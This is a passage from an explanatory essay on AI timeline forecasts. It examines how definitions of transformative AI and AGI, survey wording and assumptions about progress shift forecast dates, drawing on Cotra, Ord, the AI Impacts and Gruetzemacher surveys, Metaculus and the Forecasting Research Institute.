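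According to Sarma and colleagues, progress since 2020 has been faster than Cotra's original report assumed, both in computing power and in how efficiently AI uses it. In 2022 Cotra published an update with earlier dates, and later analyses that put newer trends into this kind of model get central estimates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power, one of the method's inputs, differ by several orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the result by decades.

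These revisions don't show whether the original forecasts were good. The 2036 deadline is still more than nine years away, and even after it passes, the outcome may be weak evidence, because events with a 10 percent probability fail to happen nine times out of ten.

### Less than 1 percent by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 paper, gives a probability of only 0.4 percent. That would contradict a 10 percent chance by 2036 if both estimates were for the same milestone, but the milestones are very different. The paper is about AI that can learn to do nearly any human task, including physical ones, and can run for about $25 an hour. It predicts that early versions of AGI will be expensive and uneven, and such systems wouldn't count. AI that automated nearly all research but couldn't teach a child to swim might therefore meet Karnofsky's definition but not the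 paper's.

They reached 0.4 percent by dividing the path to this milestone into steps and multiplying. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

They gave a 60 percent chance that researchers would find good enough algorithms in time. Given that, they gave a 40 percent chance that AI could learn the tasks fast enough, and if it could, a 16 percent chance that it would be cheap enough to run. Those three steps bring the probability down to 3.8 percent, and the remaining ones reduce it by another factor of about ten.

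Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. One author pointed out, for example, that if the right algorithms arrived only in 2038, very little time would be left to train AI on nearly every human task. The 40 percent estimate therefore has to account for all the dates when the algorithms might arrive.

Multiplying also makes the result very sensitive to small changes in each step's probability. Ten steps at 58 percent each give 0.4 percent overall, but raising each to 80 percent gives 11 percent.

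The main reply came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many separate things to go right. The commenter compared it to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The total has a one in two chance of being above average, but someone who thought all five numbers had to be above average would put the chance at one in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive computers.

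The reply was that the multiplied probabilities were conditional, so they already allowed for success at one step making the others easier. This answers only part of the objection. The product is the probability that every step happens, which equals the probability of reaching the milestone only if every step is necessary.

The definition requires a low running cost. Whether AI also needs the new training methods in the 40 percent step is a question of fact, and the commenter thought it did not need them. AI that learned no faster than people, but ran ten times as fast, could gain 20 years of research experience in two years and then help to automate physical work. The commenter also conceded that one of the criticisms was unfair, since the paper does consider AI that is much more efficient than the brain.

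A forecaster can also easily overestimate the chance of reaching the milestone by treating the possible routes to it as independent. If seven independent routes each had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 79 percent. But the routes probably depend on many of the same things, such as continued investment, so they would tend to fail together.

The paper's demanding definition explains much of the disagreement, but the commenter also disputed several of the probabilities. The commenter expected AI to be transformative well before it could learn as quickly as people. Someone could accept the paper's 0.4 percent estimate and still think AI will probably be able to do half of paid tasks by 2043.

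### Scenarios that assume a date

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* shows how officials use dated scenarios. It combines six uncertainties, including how rapidly AI will improve, into five stories about the future. The stories leave out anything the British government might do in response, so that officials can use them to test policies. They aren't mutually exclusive, and the real future is expected to contain parts of each.

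Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast when its title includes a year. According to Ord, 2027 had once been Kokotajlo's median date for AI able to replace people in 99 percent of fully remote jobs. By the time he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*, he thought such AI would probably take longer, and the year had become an example of how things might go if it arrived early. Many news outlets reported the year as a precise prediction. Ord worries that when 2027 passes without such AI, people will dismiss everyone associated with the scenario.

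Ord's own essay contains a short scenario for 2035. He supposes that transformative AI arrives that year, by which he means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Then he considers what else might have changed by then:

- The United States would be in the presidential term after next, and different companies might be leading in AI.
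- China would have had 13 years since the start of American export controls to build its own chip industry, and might have invaded Taiwan.
- Increasingly powerful AI might already have caused double-digit unemployment, with strong effects on public opinion and regulation.

The unemployment in this scenario comes before AI that Ord would call transformative. AI might therefore be able to do half of paid tasks years before 2035. A government that used 2035 as the date for that milestone could prepare too late for job losses.

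Elsewhere in the essay, Ord suggests that AI would also be transformative if it made 50 percent of people permanently unemployable. This is a much more extreme threshold than AI being able to do half of all tasks, in which case everyone might still have a job doing the other half.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord gives a range of dates for transformative AI rather than predicting 2035. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He argues that everyone should have a similarly broad distribution because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are very uncertain themselves.

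He warns policymakers not to treat the uncertainty as permission to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. For example, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year shouldn't act as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until the date is clear, since by then there may be time for only the crudest responses.

He recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, while keeping some projects that take years to pay off. If a project is valuable only if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is

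V × P(T > t)

where V is its value if it finishes in time and t is when it pays off. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He adds that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now than later, because fewer people are doing it.

This is good advice, but two broad forecasts can still lead to opposite choices. Suppose a long project would be worth twice as much as a short one that pays off almost immediately. With Ord's 80 percent chance of finishing in time, the long project is worth 1.6 times as much as the short one. If it pays off in January 2033 and we use Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance is only 37 percent, and the long project is worth about three quarters as much as the short one.

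Some of the breadth also comes from differing definitions. Ord warns readers to check that they are comparing the same milestone, but the curves he uses as evidence of uncertainty cover several, from replacing remote workers to doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Combining them would make anyone's timeline too broad for a single milestone. His conclusion still holds, because Kokotajlo's forecast for one milestone already spans more than two decades.

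Sarma and colleagues also recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues add that a probability alone doesn't help an official decide what to do, because it doesn't show whether a policy would change that probability. It would be more useful to forecast the probability of transformative AI by 2035, P(T ≤ 2035), both with and without the policy.

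### What makes a forecast possible to score

A vague milestone can still be good enough for planning. Ord compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly decide to rope themselves together when they are inside the cloud, even though they will later disagree about exactly when they entered it. Someone who wants to find out whether a forecast was any good needs a sharper boundary. For AI that can do half of paid tasks by 2035, this would take four things:

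- A fixed task set: a list of paid tasks from a stated year, with their weights.
- A pass mark: how well, how reliably and how cheaply AI has to do each task, and how much human help it can have.
- A judge: a named person or organisation that will run the tests and decide borderline cases, with a rule for what happens if developers refuse access to their best systems.
- A deadline: a date, and a decision about what has to happen by then. AI might pass in a company's laboratory in November 2035, but the judge might not confirm it until the following spring.

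The forecaster also has to give an exact probability. Karnofsky's "at least 10 percent" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent, which would receive very different scores.

One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 55 percent forecast scores 0.20 if AI reaches the milestone in time and 0.30 if it doesn't, while a 20 percent forecast scores 0.64 or 0.04. If a forecaster really believes the probability is p, the score she expects is

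(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

One result is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Suppose one person gives a 0.4 percent chance that AI will reach a milestone by 2043, and another gives 10 percent. If AI doesn't reach it, the first person will look right but could still have been badly wrong about the probability, because that result was only about 1.1 times as likely on their forecast as on the second person's (99.6 percent against 90). If AI does reach it, that result was 25 times as likely on the second person's forecast.

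Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't happened. They add that skill with short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasting platforms use concrete criteria, but these tend to be narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI, which probably makes their dates earlier.

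Forecasters could build a track record sooner by also predicting when AI will be able to do 10, 20 and 30 percent of the tasks on a fixed list. Judges could score some of those forecasts within a few years. The results would all depend on the same progress in AI, so three correct forecasts would be weaker evidence of skill than three on unrelated subjects. Someone who was right about the first 30 percent could still be wrong about when AI will reach 50 percent, especially if the next tasks required robots.

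## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, AI researchers typically expected AI to be able to do half of paid human tasks in ten years and nearly all of them in 50. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set their threshold for transformative AI at half of economically useful work. Because respondents gave dates for five levels of ability, their answers show how much a forecast depends on the threshold.

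### Half of paid tasks by 2028

Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 406 randomly chosen people at three conferences that summer to take their survey, and 164 completed it. Of these, 119 were from ICML and IJCAI, which are big general conferences on machine learning and AI, and 45 were from HLAI, which was specifically about human-level AI.

For each milestone, respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI could do the tasks at least as well as a typical human. Here are the median answers, in years from 2018:

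| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems together can do 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| AI systems together can do 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| A single system can do 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| AI systems together can do 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| A single system can do 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent of tasks moved the median forecast date 15 years later, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent added another 25 years.

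Fifteen respondents thought at least one milestone would never happen. All of them ruled out both 99 percent milestones, but only five ruled out the 50 percent one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left these answers out of their calculations, so the 50-year medians are probably a little too early.

People at HLAI expected every milestone sooner than the others did. After adjusting for job, region and gender, the wait they predicted was about a third shorter for half of tasks, though that difference could be due to chance. For a single system that could do 99 percent of tasks, the wait they predicted was less than half as long. Perhaps people who attend a conference on human-level AI are more likely to think it is close.

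Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked what percentage of tasks AI could do at fixed dates. The median answers were 21.5 percent in 2018, 40 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2028. If the share rises steadily between the last two dates, AI can do half of tasks in early 2026, about two and a half years before the median date in the table. The same people answered both questions, so the difference must come from how they responded to the wording. Individual answers to the fixed-date question covered the whole possible range, and the researchers thought they had little value as numerical forecasts.

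The first median date, 2028, is now close enough to compare with evidence. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate on text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent in early 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. This gives the forecast some support, but they counted work as successful if its quality was minimally sufficient, which may be a lower standard than a typical human meets. They also included only tasks that a language model can attempt.

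Counting physical work makes the milestone much harder to reach. About 62 percent of American workers are in cognitive occupations, so if every worker counts equally, AI that did no physical work would have to do about 81 percent of cognitive work to reach half of the total. The best score so far on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, is about 16 percent.

The answers for 2018 make the forecast even harder to judge. The median respondent thought AI could already do more than a fifth of paid tasks, when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected only 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026. Some respondents may have counted industrial robots and ordinary software as AI. AI may already have passed 50 percent by that loose standard, but it seems unlikely to reach 50 percent by 2028 under a strict one that includes physical work.

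### "Every task" and "every occupation"

AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers two very similar questions since 2016. Some respondents estimate the date of high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimate the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

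Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it has been much later in every survey:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
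| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The combined forecasts from 2016 were 45 years for every task and 120 years for every occupation. They use each person's probabilities for several dates. The original paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also lists a median response of 100 years for every occupation. The way researchers combine the answers can therefore move the date by about 20 years, even when the definition stays the same.

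AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the forecasts were already more than 18 months old when they appeared. About 10 percent of the researchers invited responded, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the conferences and in the journal AI Impacts recruits from.

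Since 2016, the gap between the forecasts for every task and every occupation has shrunk in years but grown as a ratio. In 2016, respondents expected to wait 2.7 times as long for every occupation as for every task. In 2024, they expected to wait 4.1 times as long.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the delay could arise because full automation requires businesses to deploy the machines as well as have them available. But the definition only requires that machines "could be built". The instructions for the task question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* include "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, especially when they imagined whole jobs disappearing.

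The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. In the 2023 survey, only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations considered several particular ones before the question about all of them. Imagining a machine in a surgeon's place may make full automation seem further away. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind, while "task" suggests something on a computer. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, though it thinks the definitions and the way it asked the questions may have contributed.

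In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, which are 4 and 24 years after the survey. For every occupation, the same probabilities came after 14 and 93 years. The wait was between three and four times as long at both probabilities, while the gap in years grew from 10 to 69. This fits better with people imagining a harder problem than with people adding a fixed delay for businesses to adopt the machines, which would have made the gap about the same at both probabilities.

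AI Impacts also varies how it asks for probabilities. In its "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents give the year by which they think a milestone has, for example, a 50 percent chance of being reached. In the "fixed-years" version, they give the probability that it will be reached by a certain year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That shift is much smaller than the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations.

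### Asking the same forecasters about several milestones

AI Impacts' results come from different people answering each question. Hadshar, with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which many of the same people considered several definitions of advanced AI. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. They gave these median answers:

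| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a set of programming problems | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050 | 46% by 2050 |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or causes a comparable transformation | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World GDP in one year is over 15% higher than in any previous year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

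The superforecasters gave AI a 50 percent chance of passing the four tests by 2060. But they gave only a 13 percent chance that it would replace human labour or do something equally profound by 2070, and less than a 4 percent chance of very fast economic growth by then. They thought an AI that could pass as human in conversation and write good code would be far from enough to transform the economy.

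The comparison is imperfect. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the first two questions, while 78 answered the last two in a follow-up survey. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, and it ran during the months when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The follow-up survey also produced inconsistent forecasts. It included the growth milestone twice, once as the definition of transformative AI with a deadline of 2070 and once as a plain question about growth with a deadline of 2100. The later deadline should have received at least as high a probability, but the experts' median was 16 percent for 2070 and 10 percent for 2100, and the superforecasters' was 3.8 percent for 2070 and 3 percent for 2100.

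Experts apparently found the same growth more plausible when asked about transformative AI. The term may have led them to imagine how AI could cause such growth, while the question about growth alone may have reminded them how rarely the world economy grows even 5 percent in a year. Even when a definition is precise, people may not forecast the event it describes.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts together, has two well-known questions about AGI. To count as "weakly general", a single AI system has to pass a Turing test, answer common-sense questions, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The "first general" system has to pass a longer, tougher Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

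In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median date of August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one. Hadshar reports that in October 2022 the medians were 2028 and 2040. The date for the weaker milestone has hardly moved, but the gap between the two has shrunk from about 12 years to four.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a higher standard, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts, surveyed between April 20 and May 11, gave a median forecast of an 80 percent chance that most of their panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

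The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive is later than 2050.

Forecast dates are much earlier when the definition requires AI to do "a wide range" of tasks instead of every one. In a small October poll, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent said such AI already exists, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five.

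On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research in the next couple of years, meaning it could keep the work going without people. She wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. Parity, when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would, could come a couple of years after adequacy. She thinks supremacy, when people would only get in the way, would follow within another year. Her three milestones for AI production come after that.

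She warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily "double or triple your median forecast". Her own estimates fit this fairly well. If adequacy takes two years, parity takes about four and supremacy about five, so the wait for supremacy is about two and a half times as long as the wait for adequacy. That adds only about three years, while a similar ratio in the AI Impacts surveys adds more than half a century.

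| Forecast | What AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Pass a set of tests, none of them physical | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | Median answer between 2029 and 2031 |
| Cotra, research parity | Matter more to AI research than all the people do | About 2030 |
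| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Beat the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much comes from beliefs about progress?

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still differ by decades because they disagree about progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. According to a note for METR, changing one number in the project's model can move this date between 2028 and 2050, even though the definition stays the same.

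The number describes how the difficulty of doubling AI's time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. According to the note, there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster and faster, because AGI's horizon would be infinite. But there is little data on how quickly the growth will speed up.

A simplified version shows why this matters so much. If the first doubling takes D years and each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

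T = D(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

or simply nD if r is 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. An easy milestone needs ten doublings, and a harder one needs 20.

| Each doubling takes | Years to the easy milestone | Years to the harder milestone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| The same time | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% more time than the last | 8 | 28.6 | 20.6 |

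The same change of definition adds about one year to the forecast in the top row and more than 20 years in the bottom row. People who expect progress to speed up may therefore think the definition matters much less than people who expect it to slow down do. If forecasters on Metaculus now expect faster progress than they did in 2022, that would help explain why the dates for the two questions there have moved closer together.

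Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. They write that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

### Comparing groups that answered different questions

Suppose group A expects AI to be able to do half of tasks by 2030, and group B expects it to be able to do 90 percent of them by 2050. Write m(A, 50) for group A's median date for half of tasks, and so on. We can split the 20-year difference into two parts:

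m(B, 90) − m(A, 50) = [m(A, 90) − m(A, 50)] + [m(B, 90) − m(A, 90)]

The first bracket is how much the definition changes group A's date, and the second is how much the groups disagree about the same milestone. Nobody can calculate either without knowing m(A, 90), the date group A would give for 90 percent of tasks.

If group A would say 2045 for 90 percent of tasks, the definition accounts for 15 of the 20 years between the published dates, and the groups disagree by only five. If it would say 2055, group A expects that milestone five years later than group B does, even though its published date is 20 years earlier. The 15-year gap in the 2018 survey suggests 2045, but gaps differ so much between groups and over time that it is only a rough guide.

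A milestone can't come before an easier one that it includes. AI that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also outperform the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put the harder milestone in 2042, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the easier one in 2050 or later. The stricter definition can't explain this difference, because it should have made the AI Impacts date later.

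The two groups may really disagree about progress, but the experts' date also allows time for most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes its milestone in terms of occupations, and respondents to AI Impacts' own surveys give much later dates when the question is worded that way. If the wording has the same effect on the experts, they may be less sceptical about AI's progress than their date suggests.

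Two groups may interpret an identically worded question differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of American adults and Anthropic staff. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the staff expect AI to be able to do 75 percent of their work by then, while the workers expect 28 percent.

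These answers are about different jobs, so a programmer at Anthropic and a roofer could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still answer 80 percent and 10 percent. The same surveys also asked whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of American adults said yes. Both groups were considering the same milestone, so this gap does show that the staff are more optimistic about AI. A survey could measure how much of the gap about work comes from that optimism by asking both groups what share of a programmer's job and of a roofer's job AI will be able to do.
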